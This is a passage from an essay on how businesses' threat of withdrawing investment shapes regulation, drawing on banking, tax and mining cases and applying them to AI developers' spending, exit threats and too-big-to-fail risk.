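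Some evidence suggests that governments also respond to investment itself. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate tax burdens across 16 rich democracies.

Even an official who expects a loss doesn't have to weaken the rule. She can compensate the company, agree on a common rule with other governments so that the company gains nothing by moving, or accept the loss because the rule is worth it. All of these are harder than leaving a clause out of a draft, which few people will notice. Compensation costs money, international agreement takes years, and a cancelled project makes the news.

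If so, structural power should operate mostly at the drafting stage, as Hacker and Pierson's account also implies. Young's *Not by structure alone* found evidence of such a pattern in American securities regulation, where structural power influenced the initial proposals but played a weaker and more conditional role in the policymaking that followed.

### A hypothetical threshold for giving way

The decision to accept the loss or weaken the rule can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in the official's mind, that the rule will cause the company to leave. Let *L* be what the country would lose if it did, and *B* the benefit of the rule. A government that weighs only these things gives way if

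*p* × *L* > *B*

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a project worth $2 billion to the host country, and a proposed safety rule has an expected benefit of $300 million. The government gives way if it thinks the chance of exit is above 15%, because 15% of $2 billion is $300 million. An official who puts the chance at 10% expects to lose $200 million and keeps the rule, while a colleague who puts it at 20% expects to lose $400 million and drops it. They agree about the value of the project and the rule, and may have read the same letter from the company, but they reach different decisions because they disagree about the chance of exit.

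The company therefore only needs officials to think the chance of it leaving is 20% rather than 10%, and one ambiguous remark by its chief executive might achieve that.

In the inequality, *p* should include only the additional chance of exit that the rule creates. If the developer already had a 40% chance of going elsewhere because of electricity prices, and the rule raises this to 50%, *p* is 10%. An official who uses 50% will blame the rule for a departure that was quite likely anyway. *L* should be the net loss, after workers find other jobs and other companies use the site.

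The benefit is the hardest part to estimate, because much of a safety rule's value may come from preventing a rare disaster, and some of the people it protects live abroad. If the official counts only the third of the benefit that goes to her own country's residents, *B* falls to $100 million and the threshold falls to 5%.

Partial concessions have a similar effect. A softer version of the rule might keep $200 million of the benefit and remove any reason to leave. Switching to it gives up only $100 million, so a 5% chance of exit is again enough to justify the switch. On these numbers, a government facing a 10% risk of exit would soften the rule but not abandon it. Governments will therefore probably soften rules more often than they abandon them, at least where a rule is easy to soften.

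### Where a company builds and where it sells

The credibility of an exit threat depends heavily on what triggers the rule. If a country regulates every model trained on its territory, a developer can avoid the rule by training abroad and still sell its models to customers in the country. It would lose a training site but no sales, so officials have good reason to take the threat seriously.

If the rule instead covers every model sold in the country, wherever the company trained it, the developer can't avoid the rule by moving its laboratory. It would have to stop selling its models there.

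Suppose complying with the sales-based rule costs the developer $100 million a year, and its sales in the country are $3 billion a year. Leaving would pay off only if the developer's profit were less than about 3 cents on each dollar of sales, so a threat to leave is not credible. If officials put the chance of withdrawal at 2% and value the developer's presence at $2 billion, as before, they expect to lose $40 million. That is far less than the rule's $300 million benefit, so they should keep the rule.

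The developer could still threaten to cancel a planned laboratory in retaliation. If it did cancel, it would lose a site it had chosen for good reasons and still have to comply with the rule. Officials might believe an angry executive would do this once, but they have less reason to expect it from a company that answers to investors.

A better reason to leave is to discourage other countries from copying the rule. If ten others copied it at the same cost, compliance everywhere would cost $1.1 billion a year. A developer that makes $600 million on its $3 billion of sales might give up this one market if it thought leaving would deter the others. But those governments might copy the rule anyway.

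The size of a country's market also limits the costs it can impose. A country where the developer sells only $50 million a year can't impose a $100 million cost and expect the developer to stay. Small countries can partly get around this by copying a rule already in force in a larger market, because a developer that has done the tests once can often reuse the results.

Culpepper points out that dependence runs in both directions. He observes that the largest American banks earn most of their money in the United States and so depend on the goodwill of American authorities. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the EU market similarly relies on developers wanting European customers.

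### What the argument needs

The argument works against a particular safety rule only if the investment is mobile. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* distinguishes existing capital, whose returns a government can efficiently tax, from new investment, which taxes discourage. A finished data centre is hard to move, but a developer can move a planned one to another country and lose only some architects' fees. The developer should therefore have most leverage before construction starts and less once the data centre is running, until it plans another.

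The threat also has to be credible, meaning that the company would be better off leaving than complying. A developer may be able to move its laboratory and still gain nothing from it, for example if the rule applies to sales regardless of where the laboratory is.

The government must also lack a good substitute for the developer. If another company would take over the site and hire most of the staff, the loss in the first hypothetical might fall from $2 billion to $200 million. The government should then keep its $300 million rule even if the developer is certain to leave.

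Finally, officials have to believe the threat, because the inequality depends on their estimate of the probability. Better information can therefore change a company's leverage even if its plans stay the same. A ministry that learns that a developer has already signed a long electricity contract at the site should lower its estimate of *p*, and may then conclude that the rule is worth adopting.

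## What banking and taxation show

AI safety rules are so new that researchers can follow few disputes over them from beginning to end. Governments have been arguing with banks and multinational companies for much longer, and in a few cases there is good evidence of what officials feared and whether it changed their decision.

### The bank that could refuse

In October 2008, the American and British governments decided to put public money into their largest banks to keep the financial system from collapsing. Both wanted healthy banks to take the money as well as weak ones, because if only weak banks accepted, lenders and depositors would know which ones to avoid. Taxpayers would also do better with a stake in the banks most likely to recover.

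The US Treasury got nine large banks to accept its money, including some that didn't think they needed it. In Britain, HSBC refused, and the government had to give up its plan to recapitalise the whole industry.

Culpepper, who studied the two rescues with Raphael Reinke, attributes the difference to where the banks made their money. HSBC did a fairly small part of its business in Britain, so it could defy the British government without much harm to its business. The largest American banks earned most of their income in the United States. A healthy bank that turned down the Treasury would still have had to deal with American regulators for decades, and none refused.

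A bank rescue can cost taxpayers more when healthy banks refuse to take part. Suppose a government buys $10 billion of shares in a weak bank and $10 billion in a healthy one. The first stake loses $4 billion and the second gains $3 billion, so the rescue costs $1 billion. Without the healthy bank, it costs $4 billion. American taxpayers shared in some of the gains when the strong banks recovered, while the British government was left holding stakes in the weak ones.

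HSBC had leverage because the government's plan depended on the bank, which needed little from the government. This leverage did not come from the economy-wide fear of disinvestment that Lindblom described, or from a threat to stop lending in Britain.

The comparison does have limits. The two governments offered different terms, so HSBC may have refused partly because the British offer was worse.

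Woll (2016) has a different explanation for why some rescues cost taxpayers more than others. She compares pairs of countries with similar financial sectors: the United States with Britain, France with Germany, and Ireland with Denmark. She argues that differences in lobbying can't explain the results, and that finance had the most structural power where banks took no collective action. Governments there had no organised industry to share the cost with, so they paid for the rescues themselves. The public cost was lower where banks felt obliged to contribute to a joint rescue.

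The two accounts overlap in the British case, since HSBC's refusal was also a failure of the industry to act together, but they have different implications. If Woll is right, a government may want companies to be well organised, because it can then ask them to share a burden. On Culpepper and Reinke's account, the ability to reduce each company's future income helps a government most.

American regulators have used that ability on foreign banks too. Culpepper points to research by Patrick Emmenegger on Swiss bank secrecy. Swiss law protected that secrecy, but the United States weakened it because Swiss banks wanted to keep doing business in America.

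### Reforms that disappeared

The American government was less forceful when it wrote permanent rules for the same banks. Several options, including limits on bank size and tougher capital requirements, were missing from the 2010 reform law or became weaker when agencies put it into practice. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* asks why this happened even though the public was furious with the banks and President Obama's party controlled Congress for two years.

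The article reviews three explanations offered by others: the president's caution and choice of bank-friendly advisers, the need for Congress to confirm his appointees, and his reliance on Wall Street donations. It favors the last, which blames business influence, but argues that the banks' control over credit and jobs mattered more than the donations.

In its account, a capital strike can begin without a plan. Investment may collapse for ordinary market reasons, as it did in 2008, and companies can then bargain over its return. Officials who have been through this once may give in to a threat alone the next time.

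This is plausible, but missing reforms are weak evidence for it, because donations, lobbying and real doubts about the reforms could also have produced the same law. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what officials said when they dropped each option. *The Secret to Corporate Power*, a YES! Magazine excerpt from a book by the same three scholars, adds Chile in the early 1970s, Venezuela and Greece as places where reforming governments ran into severe economic disruption. The government got into trouble in all of these cases, but France after 1981 is a counterexample.

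British regulators raised capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. Capital here means money from shareholders and retained profits, which absorbs a bank's losses. The banks warned, as they usually do, that holding more capital would raise their costs and reduce lending. But officials had become less inclined to believe them, the Bank of England had the staff and independence to judge the claim for itself, and voters were angry. These changes came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

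### The Dutch dividend tax

In October 2017, a new Dutch coalition led by Mark Rutte announced that it would abolish the country's tax on dividends. No governing party had put this in its manifesto, and it would cost an estimated €1.4 billion a year. It would mainly benefit large listed companies and their shareholders.

Big companies had been asking for this tax cut for at least ten years. Shell, Unilever, Philips and AkzoNobel lobbied ministers from 2007, and the American Chamber of Commerce joined in from 2011. For most of that time, the Labour Party was in the coalition and would not have agreed. A right-wing government took office in 2010, but the financial crisis had left it no money for one. Since the lobbying was fairly constant, it can't explain why the government agreed in 2017 and not before.

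By then, Labour had left the government and Unilever was choosing between the Netherlands and Britain for a single headquarters. The company had just fought off a takeover bid and was planning to merge its Dutch and British halves. Britain had no dividend tax. Because both changes came in the same year, it's impossible to tell from the announcement alone which was decisive.

The next twelve months are more informative. A company that might move its headquarters can put pressure on a government by cutting or creating jobs, because the workers affected can vote against the government. It can also use the press to persuade voters who have no connection with the company. Each of these steps can fail separately, and most of them failed during those months.

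The link to jobs was weak from the start. Opposition parties quoted the Central Planning Bureau, the government's own economic forecaster, which expected no gain in employment. Rutte replied that the effect would hardly show up in the bureau's models and that he was absolutely convinced jobs were at risk. He pointed to other countries that were cutting corporate taxes, although the evidence that those cuts attract investment has little bearing on a tax on dividends.

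Public opinion worked against the companies. The press covered the plan heavily, and in April 2018 the government had to publish internal memos about it after denying that any existed. Support in polls fell from 25% in November 2017 to 13% in September 2018. The estimated cost rose to €1.9 billion. Rutte still kept the plan, even after smaller firms began to complain and the American Chamber of Commerce withdrew its support.

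On 5 October 2018, Unilever announced that it would stay in Britain. Its British shareholders had objected to moving its headquarters to the Netherlands, partly because the company would have dropped out of the FTSE 100 share index and funds that track the index would have had to sell their shares. Within hours, the Dutch government said that it would reconsider its plan to abolish the dividend tax. A few days later, it dropped the plan and promised companies other, less controversial tax breaks.

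The timing is strong evidence that the government had kept the plan because it hoped to win Unilever. A year of hostile coverage, an official forecast and very low public support had not ended it. Public opposition probably still mattered, because a popular tax cut might have survived Unilever's decision. It's also possible that Rutte had wanted to drop the plan for months and that Unilever's decision gave him a way to do it.

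The case supports Fairfield's view that structural power depends on what policymakers believe. It also shows that such beliefs can be hard to change, since Rutte saw the forecast and dismissed it. A minister who has decided that a company's location is vital may not be persuaded by any estimate, and may change course only when the company decides where to locate.

### Who could tax the rich in Latin America

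Fairfield compared tax reforms in Argentina, Chile and Bolivia. All three had opened up their economies and collected a good deal from consumption taxes, while taxing income and profits lightly. All three also needed more revenue, so she could ask why only some governments tried to get it from the rich.

Governments rarely publish the ideas they reject, so Fairfield interviewed the people who had rejected them, including three former presidents and twelve former finance ministers, and asked why they had ruled out particular taxes. Their answers are close to the evidence needed to show that they acted on an anticipated reaction, although former ministers may remember their motives as more respectable than they were.

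Argentina raised its corporate tax rate from 20% to 35%, and its revenue from taxes on income, profits and wealth grew from under 2% of GDP in 1992 to almost 6% in 2005. Chile's corporate rate was still only 17% in 2009. Revenue from the same kinds of taxes averaged 4.3% of GDP in Chile and 2.3% in Bolivia, and changed little over the period.

Argentina raised corporate taxes in the 1990s even though capital could easily leave the country, so mobile capital alone is not enough to stop a tax. Chile had both mobile capital and low taxes, but Fairfield gives mobility at most a secondary role there. Chilean business was well organised and had close ties to right-wing parties, which discouraged governments from attempting more than small increases. Someone who looked only at the tax rates might have attributed them to fear of disinvestment, when they were mostly due to political organisation.

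Argentina's farmers, by contrast, couldn't move their land abroad, and governments raised taxes on agricultural exports several times between 2001 and 2007. The government had to revoke a further increase in 2008 after sustained protests by farmers, who won through political action while still unable to relocate.

Fear of disinvestment played a larger part in Chile's 2014 tax reform, the case study in Fairfield (2015), *Structural power in comparative political economy*. President Michelle Bachelet wanted to raise money from the wealthiest to pay for education. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 had put the issue on the agenda, and Fairfield argues that they broke business's implicit veto over tax policy. But nobody mobilised in favour of the bill while it was going through Congress, and business won important concessions, which Fairfield attributes largely to structural power.

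Much of the dispute concerned profits that owners leave in their companies. To encourage investment, Chile taxed these retained profits at a very low rate and distributed profits at a higher one, which resembles Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on uninvested profits. But owners found many ways to spend retained profits without ever paying the higher rate, according to a summary of Fairfield's work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Przeworski and Wallerstein's theoretical result therefore depends on a tax authority that can tell investment from consumption.

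Bachelet's bill passed the lower house, but in July 2014 the finance minister and members of the Senate's finance committee signed an agreement to change it. The Chilean government's *Protocol of Agreement For a Tax Reform to a more inclusive Chile* (2014) kept the aim of raising 3% of GDP and called for doing so with "proper incentives for saving and investing". The most significant change, according to an article in International Tax Review, was to keep the existing system as an option for taxpayers. The same article says the agreement grew out of doubts about whether parts of the bill were constitutional, as well as concerns about investment.

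The government kept its revenue target but conceded on the design, which fits the earlier prediction that governments will soften rules more often than they abandon them.

Copper mining shows that outcomes can change even when the asset stays where it is. A proposed copper royalty failed in Chile in 2004 despite heavy public attention. In 2022, a new government proposed a tax of up to 4% on the value of copper from the largest producers, plus a tax on operating profits, and S&P Global reported fears about the effect on the industry. Chile eventually enacted a Mining Royalty Law under President Gabriel Boric, as Núñez and Valdés of PwC Chile explain in *Assessing the impact of Chile's proposed Investment Statute on the mining industry*. Mining companies had some leverage in both disputes because they could open their next mine elsewhere, so that leverage alone can't explain why the outcomes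 differed.

### Quiet politics

Salience is the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. Culpepper's best-known claim is that companies have more influence when salience is low, because few voters are watching and politicians leave the details to people who understand them. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

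Culpepper tested this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* on the rules for hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Hostile takeovers, in which a company is bought against its managers' wishes, can lead to large job losses, yet voters pay little attention to the rules and parties mostly stay out of the issue. According to the review *Quiet politics* (2011), the four countries ended up with different rules, but each adopted the ones its business elites preferred. The pattern is more convincing because managers in different countries wanted different rules.

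Companies benefit when an issue gets little public attention, because governments rely on them for technical knowledge and company representatives often sit on the committees that draft the rules. When an issue becomes prominent, company managers have to compete with unions, campaigners and politicians who want to be re-elected.

Switzerland is an example of such a change. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned that its managers had received high pay despite the failure. Campaigners collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a referendum on executive pay. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

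But Swiss business won an inheritance tax referendum that was also prominent. It argued that the tax would drive away investment and hurt smaller firms, and voters rejected the tax by a wide margin. German banks did something similar with new EU capital requirements. They campaigned publicly instead of treating the requirements as a technical matter and lobbying in private. They told small businesses and unions that the requirements would make loans harder to get, and the EU loosened them.

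Business lost the same kind of argument in Britain in 2016. Large companies that wanted Britain to stay in the European Union warned that leaving would damage the economy, and their opponents dismissed this as "Project Fear". Public attention to an issue doesn't necessarily hurt business, but it makes the outcome depend more on whether voters believe they would lose something, much as the outcome of an issue that gets little attention depends on what officials believe. Swiss voters seem to have found it easier to imagine a family firm closing because of inheritance tax than because of a limit on its boss's pay.

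Fairfield raises a stronger objection. In many of her Latin American cases, the media covered a tax proposal intensively and the decision still matched the interests of the rich much more closely than those of the average voter. Her main Chilean example is the 2004 copper royalty. She thinks organised protest counters the influence of the rich better than attention alone, and the two stages of Chile's 2014 reform fit that view.

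Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Morgan and Ibsen stress that people make an issue salient or keep it from becoming so. Companies try hardest to keep quiet the issues on which they expect to lose, so comparing quiet issues with noisy ones partly compares easy fights with difficult ones. Scandals reduce this problem because their timing has little to do with the merits of a rule, which makes the Swissair collapse a good case for Culpepper.

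Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that conditions have changed since his earlier book. Populist parties attack the experts and elite networks that gave business its access to government. Business associations are often divided, and individual companies, especially the technology giants, now matter more than associations do. Governments can benefit when companies act separately. Scott James found that when Britain decided to impose structural reforms on its banks after the financial crisis, each large bank worried about its own position and they stopped acting together. Culpepper also concedes that public attention to an issue constrains politicians only when voters get roughly the same news.

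His account of Hungary shows how a government can be noisy with one industry and quiet with another. Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks, which many voters blamed for the financial crisis, but kept making deals with German carmakers. A Bavarian bank and a Bavarian carmaker were both large foreign investors, but Hungary's growth plan relied on the carmaker.

### Which of this applies to AI

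Dependence on the home market should matter for AI developers as it did for banks. If most American developers make most of their money at home, the US government has the most leverage over them, as it did over its banks. But this leverage only helps if the government wants safety rules, as the Treasury in 2008 badly wanted the banks to accept its terms.

Revenue is a cruder measure for AI than for banking, because a developer may also depend on a country for chips, electricity or staff. Governments can change some of these dependencies. Farrell and Newman, in *Structuring Power*, argue that a company's exit options result from political struggles and so aren't fixed by globalisation.

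AI regulators may have less power over a company's future profits than bank regulators do. An American bank in 2008 could expect its supervisors to examine its books, approve or block its mergers and set its capital requirements for as long as it existed, which gave them many small ways to make life difficult for it. AI regulators mostly have fewer and blunter tools. The European Commission, for example, can restrict a model's access to the market, but that would also take the model away from European users. Officials may hesitate to do this in a minor dispute, and a developer can anticipate that.

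Officials' beliefs should matter at least as much for AI. The Dutch government had an experienced agency's forecast of how its tax cut would affect jobs. There is no comparable forecast of how a safety rule would affect a developer's investment, so a minister inclined to worry about losing that investment has less evidence to test her worry against. Rutte's reaction also suggests that better forecasts won't be enough if the decision-maker has already made up their mind.

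The point about salience is the hardest to apply to AI. AI is now a prominent subject, but voters who are worried about data centres may have no opinion on how a developer should report a dangerous test result, and the wording of a reporting duty can go unnoticed even while AI is widely debated. Campaigners also lack an advantage of the Dutch opposition, which could tell voters that the concession would cost €1.9 billion a year. Nobody can put a comparable price on leaving a testing duty out of a bill.

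Mistakes over tax are also easier to correct than mistakes over AI regulation. The Dutch government could drop its plan within days of Unilever's decision, and Chile could return to copper royalties after a failed attempt. A government that gives up a rule on open-weight models can change the law later, but it can't recall models that developers published in the meantime.

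## AI investment as leverage

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google up to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Officials would have reason to hesitate before adopting a safety rule that put even a small part of this spending at risk.

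No single country could lose all of this investment, because the totals cover projects around the world. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI and may miss capacity that the companies lease, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic appear in these accounts mainly as customers, because they rent most of their computing capacity, partly from companies that own shares in them.

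The spending is also concentrated. Among listed American firms, growth in capital spending and research budgets in 2025 came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026). Hacker and Pierson had in mind thousands of firms, each too small to matter alone, but Amazon accounts for about 30% of the four companies' planned spending. A decision by its board could visibly affect investment, and officials know which companies to contact.

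### Growth, before and after imports

GDP counts only what a country produces. In an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported by ColoradoBiz, a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds roughly $500 to American GDP. Similarly, if a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that buys foreign servers, investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract $6 billion of imports, and GDP rises by $4 billion. The subtraction removes spending that the investment figure had included, and doesn't mean that the imports did any harm.

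Economists who treated imports differently reached very different estimates of how much AI investment contributed to American economic growth in 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. Gizmodo reported both figures, along with a St. Louis Fed estimate of 39% for the third quarter.

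Even economists who subtract imports disagree about how much AI adds to GDP growth. For the last quarter of 2025, Soto and his co-authors put AI's contribution at 0.14 percentage points, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). TD Securities, quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, thought AI had lowered growth by almost 0.6 points. Their estimates of the investment are close, at 0.75 and 0.7 points, so most of the gap comes from how much they subtract for imports. TD stresses imports of semiconductors as well as computers. Timing may also matter, because a chip that arrives in December and goes into a server in February counts as an import before it counts as equipment.

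AI's contribution looked larger in the first half of 2026. Knightley (2026), who works for the bank ING, puts it at about a third of growth in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software and imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out in the third quarter, but that comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations.

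| Period | Estimate | Imports subtracted? | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | No | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | Yes | 0.14 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | TD Securities | Yes | about −0.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | Yes | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, broadest measure | No | 50% |
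| Second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, narrower measure | Yes | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Yes | about zero |

For a government weighing a company's threat to leave, the figure with imports subtracted is the better one. A company that cancels a data centre also cancels its order for foreign servers, so the country in the example above loses only $4 billion.

The true loss is probably smaller still, because AI projects compete with other businesses for workers and equipment. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analyst's warning that the rest of the economy is cutting back, but AI may be causing some of those cuts. Knightley thinks technology spending "cannibalised" other business investment, which fell for six quarters in a row. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes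 computer prices rising at an annual rate of 13% and businesses that can't find construction workers. If a developer abandons a site, some of its electricians will find other work, but not immediately, so a sudden collapse in AI spending would still hurt the economy.

Few ministers will work through these details. A minister who remembers the estimate of 92% will be far more nervous about a developer's plans than one who remembers the estimate of "basically zero". Both estimates came from respected economists.

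### Share prices

AI companies also matter to the American economy through household wealth. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in October 2026. The list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so a stricter definition of "AI-related" would give a smaller share.

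People spend a little more when their shares go up. Knightley assumes they spend an extra 1.5 cents for each dollar gained and estimates that gains since the release of ChatGPT support spending worth about 0.44% of GDP. His estimate generously credits AI with the whole rise in households' financial assets. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that economic growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth, after inflation, stopped growing in 2026. A 7% fall in share prices between June and December would be enough to keep wealth from growing.

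A president has good reason to fear a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, but an ordinary safety rule is unlikely to cause one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October 2026, after it reported slower advertising growth and kept to its spending plans, according to *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026). A testing requirement that cost Alphabet $100 million a year in perpetuity would have a present cost of about $2 billion at a 5% discount rate, less than 0.5% of that day's loss. But officials drafting a rule that would keep a company's best model off the market for a year should expect investors to react.

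### The obsolescing bargain

Even if officials know how much investment is at stake, they still have to ask how much of it could leave. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern, now known as the obsolescing bargain, that tended to occur when foreign companies opened mines and oil fields in developing countries. At first the company had the stronger bargaining position. Nobody knew whether the mine would be profitable, and the company could dig elsewhere, so the government offered low taxes and light rules to attract it. Once the mine was profitable, the company couldn't move it and the government no longer had to compensate the company for the risk, so the government raised taxes or rewrote the contract.

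Like a mine, a finished data centre can't move. But most of the money goes on the computing equipment inside, as Knightley notes, and that equipment wears out or becomes outdated within a few years. So the company has to decide repeatedly whether to keep investing.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $3 billion pays for the building and power connection and $7 billion for chips that last five years. It earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, and assuming that the company wants each outlay back within five years, it would respond to a costly new local rule as follows:

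| Annual cost of the rule | If construction hasn't started | While the chips are useful | When the chips need replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | Builds | Keeps running | Replaces them |
| $0.8 billion | Doesn't build | Keeps running | Replaces them |
| $1.5 billion | Doesn't build | Keeps running | Closes |

The middle row shows Vernon's bargain. At $0.8 billion a year, the company would not have built the data centre, because it would get back only $8.5 billion of its $10 billion. Once the building exists, the company stays, because $8.5 billion is enough to justify spending another $7 billion on chips. In the last row, the government's advantage lasts only as long as the first set of chips. A government that wants to keep the data centre can therefore impose more after construction than before it, but less than it could impose on a mine.

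How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly chips age, which companies themselves are unsure about. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed working life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That year, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic for AI chips. Soto et al. show that the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen steeply, which makes old chips harder to run at a profit. But chip shortages and rising prices in 2026 have given companies a reason to keep using old equipment.

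Unlike ore bodies, chips can be moved to another country. But the company would need a site with enough electricity, and such sites are scarce. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. While that shortage lasts, a company will find it hard to abandon a working site, and even a planned one is harder to move than it appears.

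The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in the 1980s that Vernon's pattern was much weaker in manufacturing than in mining, because a host country that depends on a steady flow of new technology continues to need the company. The same may be true of AI research, since a country that has a laboratory also wants the laboratory's next project.

Researchers can move, but their employer doesn't fully control where they go. If a developer closes its London laboratory and offers everyone there a job in San Francisco, some will refuse, and a rival in London may hire them within weeks. Britain would lose an employer but keep much of the expertise. In California, researchers can join a rival more easily because state law voids most non-compete agreements.

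A developer can also shift its research abroad without closing anything, by advertising new jobs there. This costs the company little, and officials may not notice for years. Hiring may therefore give developers longer-lasting leverage than buildings do, although a requirement to test finished models gives a company little reason to move its researchers.

### Threats to leave

The best-known threat by an AI developer to leave a market over regulation lasted two days. On 24 May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He worried that the draft might treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this sort of argument attempted blackmail. On 26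 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. OpenAI could therefore have escaped it only by giving up its European customers, which officials could guess it didn't want to do.

Three weeks later, the European Parliament adopted a position that included duties for developers of such models, and the final law includes them too. The Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, which is what OpenAI wanted, but *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had been lobbying for this since 2022. The lobbying may have helped, but the threat irritated a commissioner and had no other obvious effect.

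In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The state's attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure, because a charity controlled it and he was responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. Moving would not obviously have helped, since his authority came from assets that the charity already held in California. In October he allowed the restructuring to go ahead in return for commitments on safety and governance, and he announced that OpenAI had also committed to staying in California.

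This can be read in two ways. The attorney general turned the company's location into one of his own demands, which suggests that he had the stronger hand. But he also wanted that promise enough to announce it, so OpenAI had something to trade, and he might have insisted on more if he had cared less about keeping the company. Only records of the negotiation could show which reading is right. (Companies also warned about leaving during the fight over California's SB 1047, which belongs with the history of that bill.)

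An older dispute shows how much a substitute helps a government facing a company's threat to withdraw its technology. In January 2021, Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine if a law forced it to pay news publishers on the proposed terms. Microsoft promptly told the government it would happily expand its own search engine, Bing. Parliament passed the law the next month, and Google stayed. But the government had first softened the law, after Facebook briefly blocked news in Australia, and companies that made their own deals with publishers could hope to avoid its strictest terms.

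In all three disputes, moving offices or staff would not have avoided the rule, which made the threats harder to believe.

### Too big to fail

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out two conditions under which an AI developer could become too important to fail, as the largest banks were in 2008. An AI disaster would have to be big enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government would have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it felt obliged to prop it up. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. He thinks the second is becoming more likely under administrations of both parties.

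He worries that companies will be careless if they expect the state to pay, a problem he calls charity hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and expects the government to cover $30 billion of it. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society, because the expected damage is $500 million a year, but not for the developer, whose expected share is only $200 million. Even without a bailout, the government could help through emergency services, relief for victims, or cheap loans and contracts that help the industry recover.

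If an AI developer became too big to fail, officials would have more reason to write safety rules, since taxpayers would be paying for its accidents. After 2008, the prospect of another rescue was a main argument for making banks hold more capital. Too-big-to-fail status weakens safety rules only if officials think that a rule itself might make the company fail, or that punishing the company for breaking one would do too much harm.

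Trout also points out that a disaster may lead to a backlash rather than a rescue. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years. He considers backlash and rescue partly mutually exclusive, though governments rescued the banks and then tightened the rules on them.

His conditions concern the industry as a whole, and an industry can be essential even if each company in it is replaceable. If a developer went bankrupt, its data centres would still stand, creditors could sell its models, and its staff could find other work. A bank's failure spreads faster, because depositors panic and other banks don't get their money back. The economist Justin Wolfers argues in Platypus Economics' *Could an AI Stock Market Crash Spread Into a Financial Crisis?* (2026) that an AI stock crash need not turn into a financial crisis. He also notes that Nvidia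 helps finance the companies that buy its chips, and such links would spread the losses.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. Taxpayers would have guaranteed the loans, so lenders would have charged less interest. She wrote the same day that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would take the place of one that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. In October, however, the company had written to the White House asking it to widen a tax credit to cover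 data centres, and to provide help such as loan guarantees to the manufacturers that supply them.

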